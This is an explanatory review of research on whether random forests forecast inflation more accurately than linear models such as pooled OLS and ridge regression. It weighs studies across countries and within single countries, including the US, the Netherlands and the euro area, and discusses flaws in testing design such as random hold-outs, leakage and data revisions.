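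Testing many models makes false positives more likely. If 20 models are truly no better than the benchmark, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is 64%. The model confidence set, which Hansen and co-authors introduced in 2011, starts by testing whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again, stopping when it can no longer reject equality. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

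A large model confidence set can mean that the models are equally good, or that the data can't show which are better. Berben and colleagues use the Diebold-Mariano test for their main results and report a model confidence set in an online appendix.

### A few inflation episodes

Both methods need many independent periods in which one model could beat the other, and the inflation record contains few. Suppose two models tie in 39 of 40 years, and the forest wins the remaining year. If the years are independent, the average difference and its standard error are both one fortieth of that year's gain, so the test statistic, their ratio, is 1 in absolute value however large the gain. With equal wins in three years it is 1.78, and with four it is 2.08. A forest that is more accurate only during inflation surges would therefore need to win in about four separate surges for its advantage to be statistically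 significant. An insignificant result from a sample with one surge is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate.

A single surge in inflation can still largely determine the RMSE ratio. If a model's errors are half a point in 156 months and five points in the 12 months of a surge, the surge accounts for 88% of the total squared error over the full 14 years.

Berben and colleagues report results separately for a sample that ends in January 2019, so that even the 12-month forecasts refer to dates before the pandemic. They also track the running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's. This total climbs steadily when the model is repeatedly a little more accurate than the benchmark, and jumps when the gain comes from a single episode.

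Repeating an ordinary statistical test as new data arrive makes false alarms more likely, as Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) point out in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. They study whether the probabilities that models assign to future inflation outcomes in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland match how often those outcomes occur. Mismatches came in distinct episodes, such as the post-pandemic surge in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed these episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can offset forecasts that are too high in a later one.

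One test measures the evidence against a model's probabilities, and forecasters can check the result every month. For one-month forecasts, the chance that this measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the probabilities are right. Longer horizons need a higher threshold because the forecasts overlap. Under one rule that Grob and colleagues describe, the threshold for 12-month forecasts is about 135.

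## Does a random forest beat pooled regression across countries?

Kohlscheen's BIS study, published in November 2021 and revised in December 2022, compares a random forest with a pooled regression, using the same six predictors and 20 advanced economies for both. On observations left out of the fitting, the forest's error was 8% smaller for current-quarter inflation and 14% smaller for inflation a year ahead. However, Kohlscheen chose those observations at random rather than by date. The result is therefore good evidence that a forest describes the pooled history better than a single linear equation, but much weaker evidence that it would forecast later dates better.

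### What the forest achieved

The 4,941 observations average about 247 months per country. Eighteen of the countries are European, and the others are Canada and the United States. Kohlscheen's stated criteria for inclusion are a population of at least one million and GDP per person above $25,000. Japan meets both but is not in the sample.

He tested his 1,000-tree forest on the random third of the observations left out each time. For the linear models, he repeatedly estimated the coefficients on two thirds of the sample and predicted the rest. The table shows the RMSEs on left-out data. Those for the linear models are calculated from the RMSE ratios he reports.

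| Target | Forest | Pooled OLS | AR(1) | Forest against OLS | Forest against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.567 | 0.616 | 0.780 | −8% | −27% |
| 6 months ahead | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.724 | −10% | −24% |
| 12 months ahead | 0.429 | 0.499 | 0.581 | −14% | −26% |

For the current quarter, the model uses that quarter's oil price, exchange rate and producer prices, so the result is not a forecast. Kohlscheen describes it as a measure of fit and treats only the 6- and 12-month results as forecasts.

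He emphasises that the forest's error on left-out data, 0.567, is below even the linear models' errors on their own training data, 0.618 for OLS and 0.794 for the AR(1). Using the linear models' training errors makes the test almost no harder for the forest, because these models barely overfit and their errors are about the same on both kinds of data.

On the training data, the forest's RMSE is 0.337, which is 46% below that of OLS. On the left-out observations, the forest's error is two thirds higher than on the training data, and its lead over OLS shrinks to 8%. The 8% is the better guide to accuracy on unseen data, because the 46% mainly reflects how closely small leaves can fit the data they were grown on.

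The forest beat OLS at every tree depth Kohlscheen tried, by 2% to 8%. He doesn't report a test of whether the gaps could be due to chance. He also gives one error for the whole panel, and Berben and colleagues point out that there are no separate results for the Netherlands. The forest may have been slightly more accurate in most countries or much more accurate in a few volatile ones.

### Why is the error smaller a year ahead?

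The forest's RMSE falls from 0.567 when it explains inflation in the current quarter to 0.429 when it forecasts inflation a year ahead, even though forecasting should be harder. The errors of both linear models fall too, so the cause is probably the target variable rather than the forest.

The reported current-quarter errors appear to be in percentage points per quarter, not at an annual rate. Annualised inflation in the panel has a standard deviation of 3.20 points, and the AR(1) explains 1.7% of its variation, so the AR(1)'s RMSE should be about 3.20 × √0.983, or 3.17 points. The reported figure is 0.794, a quarter of that. At an annual rate, the forest's error is about 2.3 points and that of OLS about 2.5, so the 8% improvement is about 0.2 points, in a sample where inflation averaged 1.87%.

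The 12-month results are harder to explain. If the target were still inflation in a single quarter, the AR(1) would explain about 47% of its variation using inflation a year or so earlier, but under 2% using inflation one quarter earlier. The 12-month target may instead be an average over a longer period, which would be smoother and easier to predict. Or some seasonal variation may remain in the data, so that each quarter resembles the same quarter of the previous year. Kohlscheen obtained seasonally adjusted series from the OECD, which should have removed this variation, but the AR(1) has a negative coefficient on lagged inflation, as it might if some seasonality were left.

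Neither explanation affects the comparison between models at the same horizon, since all three predict the same target. But the table can't show whether inflation is more predictable a year ahead than in the current quarter, and the forest's lead may have grown from 8% to 14% partly because the target changed.

### How strong are the linear benchmarks?

The AR(1) is a very weak benchmark. Its equation for the current quarter is 2.113 − 0.130 × lagged inflation, so it predicts 2.1% after a quarter of zero inflation and 1.6% after a quarter of 4% inflation. Always predicting the panel average would give an error less than 1% larger than the AR(1)'s. The forest's 27% advantage over the AR(1) is therefore close to its advantage over a constant forecast.

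Pooled OLS is a stronger benchmark, explaining 39% of the variation. The forest explains about 50% on the left-out observations. A better regression would need a mean squared error about 15% lower than that of pooled OLS to match the forest.

Kohlscheen gives both models professional forecasters' expectation of inflation over the next 12 months as one of six predictors, but doesn't report how accurate this survey is alone. The survey is an obvious benchmark at the 12-month horizon. Faust and Wright found that such surveys usually beat statistical models, so a forest that beats OLS could still be less accurate than the survey. The comparison also leaves out a random walk.

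The pooled regression also has a single intercept for all 20 countries, which can make a forest look better even when inflation is perfectly linear within every country. Suppose inflation is 1% plus random noise in one country and 4% plus random noise in another, and the noise is independent over time with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Within either country, past inflation doesn't help predict future inflation. In the pooled data, however, high past inflation suggests that the observation comes from the second country, so the pooled AR(1) has a slope of 0.69.

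| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Pooled AR(1), one intercept | 1.30 |
| One-split tree, cut at 2.5% past inflation | 1.25 |
| Regression with an intercept for each country | 1.00 |

The tree beats the pooled regression because it sorts most observations into the right country, while the regression lacks a separate intercept for each country. An economist who saw only the top two rows might wrongly conclude that inflation responds non-linearly to its past values.

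Kohlscheen left country indicators out of his baseline forest to avoid country-specific predictions. He notes that the forest's errors fall further if he first adds the indicators and then drops the three or five countries whose indicators matter most, which suggests that differences between countries matter in his data. Survey expectations already capture some of these differences, since forecasters expect more inflation in countries that usually have it, so the gain from country intercepts may be modest.

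There is also enough data to estimate a richer regression, which Kohlscheen did not compare with the forest. Adding 19 country indicators, the 15 products of pairs of predictors, and two kinks in the line for each predictor (making it a linear spline) would bring the total to 53 coefficients, with about 93 observations for each. The forest's results suggest where to put some of the kinks, such as at an output gap of −1. If this regression closed most of the 8% gap, the forest's benefit would mainly be that the economist doesn't have to specify these terms. If it didn't, there would be much stronger evidence that inflation depends on more complicated interactions.

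When Baumann and co-authors introduced their 2021 study of global inflation on VoxEU, they argued that earlier work had focused on linear relationships, often in low-inflation countries over short periods, with few checks using other methods.

### When is pooling a good idea?

The choice between one equation for all countries and one for each is a trade-off between bias and variance. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, study it with the model

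$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta_i'x_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where i is the country (or other unit) and t the date. Pooled OLS forces every country to have the same α and β. A fixed-effects regression lets α differ but keeps β the same. Individual regressions let both differ.

Estimating K coefficients from T independent observations raises the mean squared error by roughly K/T of the noise variance. Kohlscheen's 247 months contain about 82 separate quarters, so giving each country its own seven coefficients would add around 9%, and giving each only its own intercept would add around 1%. Pooling avoids nearly all of this added error, but it introduces bias wherever a country's true coefficients are far from the average. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) similarly concludes that the pooled estimator is much more efficient when the slopes are the same or very similar, and can be severely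 biased otherwise.

In the simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, pooled forecasts were the most accurate when all units had the same coefficients, and fixed effects did well when only the intercepts differed. In other cases, the best methods were averages of pooled and individual forecasts or an empirical Bayes method, which moves each unit's coefficients towards the group average, and moves them further when the units look more alike.

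They then forecast 187 subcategories of consumer prices, where the trade-off is the same as across countries. The individual regressions were the least accurate method for 44% of the series and the pooled regression for 40%, although the pooled regression was also the most accurate for 20%. Empirical Bayes beat the individual regressions for 98% of the series and was never the least accurate. A pooled regression can therefore be a risky benchmark, because it does well for typical series and badly for unusual ones. Empirical Bayes would be a harder linear benchmark for a forest to beat, and it is still simple enough to write as one equation per country.

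Pooling has advantages when each country's history is short. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data (2022)* found that training simple statistical models on many countries instead of the United States alone lowered errors on US data by about 12% on average. Models trained without any US data kept most of that gain, which suggests that data from other countries can help forecast a country absent from the training data, at least for the macroeconomic forecasts in that study.

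### What random omission does in this panel

The main weakness of Kohlscheen's test is that leaving out observations at random causes leakage from neighbouring months and from other countries. When the split leaves out one country in a given month, about 13 of the other 19 remain in the training data for that month.

Two of the six predictors, the oil price and global producer-price inflation, have the same value in every country at a given date, and together they almost identify the date. A tree can use narrow ranges of the two to isolate a few months, such as the worst part of the 2008 oil-price collapse, and then predict inflation in Portugal partly from inflation in Spain in the same months. A pooled regression can't do this because it has one oil coefficient for the whole sample.

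This ability doesn't help a forecaster at the end of the sample, who has no outcomes from any country for the months ahead.

The results at different tree depths fit this concern, though they don't prove it. With 1,000 trees, the forest's advantage over OLS is 8% when it can split groups as small as four observations, 5% when it stops at 60, and 2.5% when it stops at 120. Kohlscheen concludes that overfitting from deep trees does little harm in his data. Deep trees would do well on a random test if inflation really had fine-grained non-linearities, but also if the forest were looking up neighbouring months and countries, which requires small leaves.

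Adding an indicator for each date to the regression could separate the explanations. In a random test, the regression could then estimate each month's common shock from the countries still in the training data. If its accuracy rose to match the forest's, shared shocks would explain much of the forest's lead. The date indicators would be useless for real forecasting, since no one can estimate a coefficient for a future month.

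Kohlscheen's robustness checks change the period over which he measures oil prices and exchange rates, the depth of the trees, and the inflation measure, but not how he leaves out observations. His 6- and 12-month results are more relevant to forecasting than the current-quarter fit because they use predictors from before the outcome, but the random split still lets the forest train on data from later years. The sample also ends in mid-2021, before most of the inflation surge.

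### Ninety-one countries in date order

Few multi-country studies compare forests with linear models in a time-ordered test, and none seems to repeat Kohlscheen's comparison of one pooled forest with one pooled regression in that way. The closest large study, by Medeiros, Schütte and Soussi (2023) in *Global Inflation*, covers 91 countries with monthly data from 1980 to 2019. For each country and horizon, they fitted the models on a rolling window of about 20 years and tested the forecasts from March 2000 to December 2019.

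Each country has its own forest and its own regressions, so the coefficients are not pooled. The international predictors are other countries' inflation rates, a world average and a regional average. With the country's own past inflation and indicators for the calendar month, there are 108 potential predictors. The target is average monthly inflation over the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months.

The table gives each model's average RMSE across the 91 countries, divided by that of a random walk.

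| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR model | 0.814 | 0.777 | 0.866 | 1.153 |
| AR with world and regional averages | 0.801 | 0.754 | 0.829 | 1.111 |
| Elastic net | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.840 | 1.128 |
| Neural network | 0.778 | 0.744 | 0.809 | 1.063 |
| Random forest | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.750 | 0.970 |

The forest has the lowest average error at every horizon. Its error is 6% below the elastic net's at one month and 14% below at 12 months, a range close to Kohlscheen's. This is a much fairer comparison than one with an AR(1), because the elastic net is a penalised regression given the same large set of predictors. The result is the best evidence that forests can beat linear models across countries on later data.

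The forest's lead over the random walk shrinks to 3% at 12 months. Medeiros and colleagues suggest this is because inflation spreads between countries mostly within a year. Seasonality probably contributes too. Their data aren't seasonally adjusted and their random walk has no calendar indicators, so at short horizons it projects the seasonal pattern of recent months onto different months. At 12 months, the past and future averages both cover a full year, so the problem disappears. The large gains at one to six months may therefore partly reflect this weakness in the random walk. The comparison with the elastic net doesn't have this problem, because both models have the calendar indicators.

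The averages also depend heavily on a few countries. Brazil had hyperinflation early in the sample, and those months stayed in the training windows for years. At the 12-month horizon, the elastic net's error for Brazil was 7.1 times the random walk's, while the forest's was 1.1 times. Brazil accounts for 30% to 60% of the gap between the two models' 12-month averages, a range that allows for rounding in the published errors. Bolivia and Peru also had hyperinflation and may add to the gap.

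The forest probably handled the hyperinflation months better because its trees could put them in separate leaves, while a linear model had to fit them and the calmer months with the same coefficients. This helps a forecaster who must use such data, but it matters less for Switzerland. An economist forecasting Brazilian inflation in 2005 could also have started the regression's training data after the hyperinflation. Brazil has little effect on the averages at the one-month horizon, so it can't explain the forest's lead there.

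Results for other large economies are mixed. In the United States, the AR model beat the forest at one, three and six months, with the forest's error 12% higher at one month. In the United Kingdom, the forest beat the elastic net only at six months. In Japan, its error was 3% to 6% lower than the elastic net's up to six months and about the same at 12 months. In Nigeria, the forest's lead was slight at one month but reached 18% at 12 months.

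Across all countries and horizons, the forest was the most accurate model in 28% of cases, just ahead of an average of the forest, neural network and elastic net at 26%. The forest beat the random walk significantly in 86 countries when Medeiros and colleagues tested the four horizons together, but that test does not compare it with the linear models. Its lead over the random walk grew steadily through most of the period at the shorter horizons and jumped in the 2008–09 recession. At horizons up to six months, the lead was larger in countries and years with more volatile inflation.

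### Newer and smaller tests

*Forecasting with Deep Pooled Panel Neural Networks* (Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues, 2026) pools data across countries and keeps the time order, but its flexible model is a neural network instead of a random forest. It forecasts quarterly inflation in the G7 countries from past inflation, core inflation, energy prices and unemployment. The data start in 1995, and the test runs from 2007 to 2024 with an expanding window.

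The linear model in the comparison is a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. Its slopes are the same in every country but its intercepts differ, so it is close to a pooled regression with country effects. It hardly improved on a separate AR(1) for each country. Four and eight quarters ahead, its RMSE was within about 1% of the AR(1)'s in every country. One quarter ahead, the pooled neural network's error was 35% to 56% below the AR(1)'s in every country except Japan, where it was 8% above.

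Chronopoulos and colleagues also fitted a separate neural network to each country. Outside Japan, the pooled network was more accurate than the separate ones in 19 of 24 comparisons, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Inflation rose less in Japan after the pandemic than in the other six countries, and training on their data pushed the forecasts for Japan too high. When the test period ends before the surge in inflation, the pooled network becomes the best model for Japan too.

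These gains are surprisingly large, and they are just as large eight quarters ahead as one quarter ahead, although predictive information normally fades with the horizon. To halve the error two years ahead in a test that includes the 2021–22 surge, the network would have had to predict much of the surge from a handful of ordinary indicators available in 2019 and 2020. Other researchers should reproduce the result before anyone relies on its size. Even if reproduced, it would support flexible pooled models in general, not random forests in particular.

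Smaller date-ordered tests are less favourable to flexible models. In *When Do Tree-Based Models Fail?*, İldeş (2026) forecast energy inflation one month ahead in Türkiye, South Africa, Mexico and Poland, using only past values of energy inflation from 2002 to 2022. On average, none of the random forest, OLS and ridge regression models beat a random walk, and in some countries the tree-based models were significantly worse. Their disadvantage was largest when inflation was high, which is consistent with their inability to predict above the range of their training data. Whether that pattern is statistically significant depends on how the test treats shocks that the four countries share. Energy prices are also much more volatile than overall inflation, and a forest with no other predictors has few interactions to find.

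Grob and colleagues tested a random forest that forecasts the whole range of possible outcomes for the United States and the euro area. It improved at longer horizons, which they attribute to its use of longer inflation lags, but simple no-change forecasts still did surprisingly well. Plat's bachelor's thesis, *Inflation Everywhere* (2022), pooled European countries in a forest that lets regression coefficients vary with economic conditions. This hybrid beat an ordinary forest, but only when inflation was moderate.

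Yilmazkuday (2026), in *Forecasting Global Inflation*, forecasts a single world inflation rate built from 184 countries. The test uses first-release data for its 103 predictors. Yilmazkuday did not select a random forest at any horizon, choosing instead a linear support vector regression at one month, a Gaussian process regression at three and 12 months, and a neural network at six months.

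## Does a random forest beat linear models within a single country?

A random forest is slightly more accurate than the best linear model in the United States, less accurate than ridge regression in the Netherlands, and about as accurate as linear models in the euro area. Most of these single-country tests forecast in time order, so they avoid the random hold-out that weakens Kohlscheen's result. Their weakness is usually the choice of comparison model. If a forest with 500 predictors beats an AR model with two or three, the improvement may come from the extra data. Measuring what the trees added requires a comparison with a linear model that uses the same 500 predictors.

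### The American result

The best-known evidence for forests is a study of US consumer prices published in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2021. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2017), the conference version, gives the errors at each horizon for two separate periods. The data come from FRED-MD, a public monthly database of more than 100 US economic series. The researchers dropped series with gaps, which left 124, and adding lags brought the number of predictors above 500. They forecast inflation in a single month, 1 to 12 months ahead.

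The table divides each model's RMSE by that of a random walk forecast, which here is last month's inflation rate. The last column averages all 12 horizons. The adaptive lasso runs the lasso a second time and penalizes predictors more heavily if their coefficients were small in the first round.

| Period | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | AR model | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
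| | Adaptive lasso | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | Ridge | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| | Random forest | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 2001–2015 | AR model | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| | Adaptive lasso | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | Ridge | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The forest's error is about a fifth below the random walk's in the first period and 27% below it in the second. Most of this gap arises because the random walk is a poor benchmark. It uses a single month's inflation as its forecast, including all of that month's noise. Suppose inflation in two months a year apart varies independently around a steady average, with variance $\sigma^2$. The random walk's error then has variance $2\sigma^2$, while the error from forecasting the average has variance $\sigma^2$, so the average's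 RMSE is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, times the random walk's. A forecaster who knew only the right average would therefore do about as well as the forest did at 12 months.

The forest's average lead over the AR model is 7% in 1990–2000 and 9% in 2001–2015. Its lead over ridge, which had the same large set of predictors, is 3% and then 2%. Ridge achieves 88% of the forest's improvement on the random walk in the first period and 95% in the second. Monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points in the second period, so by the same rough calculation the forest's lead over ridge amounts to less than a hundredth of a percentage point of monthly inflation.

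The random forest's lead is small but appears at most horizons. Medeiros and colleagues ran five penalised regressions. Even against the best of the five at each horizon, chosen with hindsight, the forest has the lower error in 18 of 24 cases, ties in three and loses in three. The 24 cases amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests, because the models forecast much the same months at every horizon.

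The 2017 figures don't fully support the researchers' conclusion, in the 2019 working-paper version, that the forest "dominates all other models". Their tables include a count that appears to show at how many horizons each model stays in the model confidence set. The forest is in the set at all 12 horizons in both periods. But in 2001–2015, between 8 and 17 of the 18 other models are also in it at each horizon, including the AR model at six horizons. The forest is alone in the set only at the 12-month horizon in 1990–2000.

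The published version has the same problem. Berben and colleagues report that its model confidence set p-values, averaged over horizons, are 0.95 for the forest and 0.77 for ridge. The procedure excludes a model only when its p-value is low, so an average of 0.77 gives no general reason to exclude ridge.

The forest's advantage comes from avoiding large errors. In 2001–2015 it had the smallest error of the 19 competitors in only 4% to 11% of months, depending on the horizon, but it had the largest error in just 2% to 3%. The random walk had the smallest error more often than the forest at nearly every horizon, but it also had the largest error in 23% to 36% of months. RMSE squares the errors, so large ones count disproportionately, which favors the forest. Ridge regression avoids large errors at least as well, and had the largest error in at most about 1% of months.

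The gap is even smaller in recessions. Over 1990–2015, the forest's average lead over ridge was 3% in expansions and under 1% in recessions. For forecasts one month ahead in a recession, the forest barely improved on the random walk. Its error was 0.98 times the random walk's, compared with 0.91 for the lasso and 0.81 for an average of linear regressions fitted to many resamples.

These results look different from the US results in the 91-country study, where the AR model beat the forest at horizons up to six months. The forest's extra predictors in that study were mainly other countries' inflation rates, with almost no domestic data. This suggests that much of the gain over an AR model in the results here comes from the domestic series, which a ridge regression can also use. This evidence is weak, because the two studies also differ in the years they cover and in what they forecast.

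### Later years and other countries

*The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning* (Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva, 2024) extended the American study to 2022, added many more models, and applied them to Canada and the United Kingdom. According to Berben and colleagues, who review this literature, the forest's advantage held in the UK but was less convincing in Canada. In the United States, the forest did worse from 2020 onward than before.

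The same review reports mixed results for several other countries. For Japan, Maehashi and Shintani (2020) found that a random forest and boosted trees (in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) beat an AR model at all but very short horizons. For India, Das and Das (2024) found the forest much more accurate than an ARIMA model (an autoregression that can work with changes in inflation instead of its level), but only when the test included the pandemic. On earlier data, the ARIMA model was hard to beat.

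Araujo and Gaglianone (2023) found that machine-learning models often outperformed traditional ones in Brazil. This is limited evidence for forests, because economists commonly count ridge and the lasso, which are linear models, as machine learning. In China, Huang and co-authors (2025) found that the models that beat the standard benchmarks were penalised linear regressions.

In the Japanese and Indian results, a random forest beats a model based on past inflation. In the American results, both a random forest and ridge regression do. The Japanese and Indian comparisons don't include a penalised linear regression such as ridge, so an economist can't tell how often one would also have beaten the model based on past inflation.

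### Ridge wins in the Netherlands

The Dutch study is the clearest case of a random forest forecasting less accurately than a linear model given the same data. Berben and colleagues compared about 60 versions of their models over 2010–2023, on headline, core and services inflation and on inflation in industrial goods other than energy. Ridge regression, a linear model, was the most accurate overall. Three ridge versions beat the benchmark, a random walk with drift, at every horizon from 1 to 12 months for core and services inflation, and at seven or more horizons for goods. No model consistently beat the benchmark for headline inflation. One likely reason is that few of the 129 data series cover energy and food prices.

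The tree-based models did relatively poorly. Only one of them, a random forest with statistical summaries of the data added to its predictors, beat the benchmark consistently. In the model confidence set, ridge had higher p-values than the forest for every inflation series except goods. The pandemic doesn't explain the trees' poor results, since they did even worse when the test period ended before it.

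How the researchers built the forecast mattered as much as the type of model. Ridge was the worst of the machine-learning models with direct forecasts of the year-on-year rate but the best with path-average forecasts, which chain together predictions of each monthly change.

A year-on-year inflation rate h months ahead contains 12 monthly changes, of which 12 − h have already happened. The path-average method uses the actual values of those changes and predicts only the rest. One month ahead, it predicts only one of the twelve. A direct model has to estimate from the data how the known changes contribute to the rate, and a ridge penalty makes this harder because it shrinks the coefficients on recent inflation along with all the others.

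This head start can't be the whole explanation, because it is gone at 12 months, yet the path-average method helped more at longer horizons for headline and goods inflation. Berben and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can learn to forecast each month separately more easily than the whole year at once.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers ran the forest with its software's default settings but tried two ways of choosing ridge's penalty. They also tried cutting the 532 predictors to about 30 before growing the trees, as some economists recommend, but this brought only modest gains.

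A reversal between the two countries isn't very surprising when the American forest's lead over ridge was only 2% or 3%. The Dutch models were also fitted on only 18 years of data, whereas the American data went back 30 years before the first forecast. Splits and interactions take more data to estimate than a heavily penalised linear model, so a short history could favour ridge. Nobody has tested this by giving the American forest an 18-year window.

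Another Dutch study, by Vedder and van de Winkel (2024), found that several machine-learning models forecast consumer prices significantly better than an AR model. The two studies are compatible, because a forest might be no more accurate than ridge even if ridge beats an AR model by a wide margin.

### Good at a year, poor at a month

In an August 2026 study, Grob and colleagues compared a distributional random forest with an ARIMA model that predicts the next change in year-on-year inflation from the latest change. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, for forecasts starting in 1986 for the United States and at the end of 1999 for Switzerland. Both samples run to April 2025.

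| Country | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No change | 0.398 | 0.865 | 1.265 | 1.864 |
| | ARIMA | 0.362 | 0.849 | 1.254 | 1.873 |
| | Random forest | 0.590 | 0.924 | 1.173 | 1.341 |
| Switzerland | No change | 0.286 | 0.561 | 0.836 | 1.254 |
| | ARIMA | 0.285 | 0.558 | 0.830 | 1.254 |
| | Random forest | 0.412 | 0.622 | 0.802 | 0.869 |

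One month ahead, the forest's error is 63% above the ARIMA model's in the United States and 45% above it in Switzerland. The ARIMA forecast starts from the exact latest inflation rate and adds a small change. The forest predicts the level of inflation by averaging what followed similar months in the past, which loses the exact latest rate. In the euro area, the forest's one-month error is 1.295, nearly four times the ARIMA model's 0.334. The forest had only about ten years of euro-area data before its first forecast, and inflation later rose far above any rate in those years.

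The ranking reverses for forecasts a year ahead, and the forest's error is 28% below the ARIMA model's in the United States and 31% below it in Switzerland. These would be among the largest gains in this literature, and they need checking. The published formula for the forest's forecast at date t includes every training pair with predictors from month t or earlier, and each pair's outcome comes h months after its predictors. Taken literally, the formula would use outcomes from up to a year after the forecast date to make a 12-month forecast.

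The formula may just be loose notation, since Grob and colleagues say their forecasts use only information available at the time. But the errors have the pattern that leakage would produce. Between 6 and 12 months, the ARIMA model's error grows by about half in both countries, while the forest's grows by 14% in the United States and 8% in Switzerland. A forecast that returns to a long-run average would also have a fairly flat error, so the pattern doesn't prove leakage. The error of the study's 20-month rolling average is equally flat in the United States, but at 12 months it is 1.907, far above the forest's 1.341.

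Even if the forecasts are clean, the comparison is weak evidence on whether random forests beat linear models, because the forest's predictors included a full year of past inflation rates and the ARIMA model used only two. A ridge regression with the same lags as the forest would have been a better comparison. Grob and colleagues also report no significance tests for the differences in accuracy.

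### The whole range of outcomes

Central banks care about the chance of very high or very low inflation as well as the most likely figure. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2024), in *Density forecasts of inflation*, tested a quantile regression forest on the euro area. This kind of forest uses the full spread of outcomes in each leaf, rather than only their average as an ordinary forest does, so it can also estimate, for example, the rate that inflation has a 10% chance of exceeding.

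The linear benchmark averages 500 vector autoregressions, each with inflation and four indicators drawn at random from the same data, estimated with a method that shrinks the coefficients. It is an unusually good choice because, like a forest, it uses random subsets of predictors and averages many models. It differs mainly in having no splits, so the gap in accuracy between the two is a fairly direct measure of how much non-linearity improves the forecasts.

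The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$CRPS(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that inflation will be at or below $x$, and $y$ is the actual rate. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at or above the actual rate and 0 otherwise. The score is in percentage points, and lower is better. It equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number.

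| Horizon | Headline, forest | Headline, linear | Core, forest | Core, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 9 months | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 12 months | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

For headline inflation, the random forest is slightly worse at the shorter horizons and 10% worse at nine months. For core inflation, it does equally well at three months and 3% to 5% better at longer horizons. Lenza and colleagues call the differences relatively small and recommend the forest as a complement to linear models.

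The models' ranking also changed at times over 2002–2022, which the averages don't show. The linear models were more accurate during the Great Recession and its aftermath, when they picked up the rebound in inflation sooner. The forest did better in the long stretch of low inflation before the pandemic, when the linear forecasts tended to be too high. Since each type of model did better in one of these two long episodes, they give little evidence for choosing either for the next one.

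### Nine predictors for both models

Agyekum and Obese (*Forecasting in the Fog*, 2026) gave a random forest and an OLS regression the same nine US predictors, including current and past inflation, unemployment, payroll growth, GDP growth and inflation in the PCE price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. They ran the test once with the latest revised data and once with the data available at each date. The design suits this question very well, but there are serious doubts about the results.

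| Horizon | Forest, vintages | OLS, vintages | Forest, revised | OLS, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.917 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| 6 months | 1.275 | 1.731 | 1.312 | 1.429 |
| 12 months | 1.906 | 2.170 | 1.801 | 1.776 |

With the original data vintages, the forest's RMSE is 6% to 26% below that of OLS. With revised data, the forest's RMSE is less than 1% lower at three months and 8% lower at six, but OLS's is about 1% lower at 12 months. At three months, repeating the latest inflation rate gives an RMSE of 0.81, which is lower than that of both models on either kind of data.

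The vintage results depend on some implausibly large revisions. Agyekum and Obese report that revisions to year-on-year PCE inflation have a standard deviation of 3.18 percentage points, against 0.10 for the CPI. A change of index base could explain this. If prices stay flat for a year but the statistical agency adopts a newer base year that rescales the index from 110 to 100, comparing the new figure with the old one gives an inflation rate of −9%.

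Calculated this way, first releases of PCE inflation would be too low after each change of base, and the apparent revisions would be upward on average, which fits the sign of the reported average, +1.4 points. Measuring real GDP in more recent dollars raises its level, so first releases of growth would be too high and the apparent revisions would be downward, which also fits the sign of the reported average, −1.8 points.

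If that is what happened and the same faulty figures went into the models, the vintage test partly measures how much a data error distorts each model's forecasts. OLS multiplies a false −9% by its coefficient and adds the result to the forecast. In a tree, the false value can only change which branch the observation follows, and the prediction is still an average of past inflation rates. The revised data should be free of this error, so the much smaller gaps in those columns are more believable.

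It is also unclear whether Agyekum and Obese dropped the training pairs whose outcomes came after the forecast date. If they didn't, that mistake would favour the flexible models in both halves of the test. Their most flexible tree model, gradient boosting, has a 12-month error 39% below the no-change forecast's, which is suspiciously good for a period that includes the 2021–22 surge. They didn't test whether the difference between the forest and OLS was significant. Using the vintages, they found no significant difference between the forest and a two-predictor Phillips curve at any horizon.

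### Official forecasts and surveys

A central bank deciding whether to adopt a random forest already forecasts inflation by other methods. The Dutch central bank produces a forecast four times a year, for up to 10 months ahead. Its staff combine linear models of the main components of inflation with separate time-series models for more than 200 detailed price categories. They then account for announced changes in VAT and energy taxes, and sometimes adjust the result using their judgement.

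None of the models that Berben and colleagues tested consistently beat this forecast of headline inflation, and it was often significantly more accurate than the models at one and two months ahead. For core and services inflation over the full period, no model improved on it by a meaningful and significant margin, not even the ridge regressions that had comfortably beaten the random walk on both series. The researchers suspect that the tax announcements explain this, since the models had no information about them.

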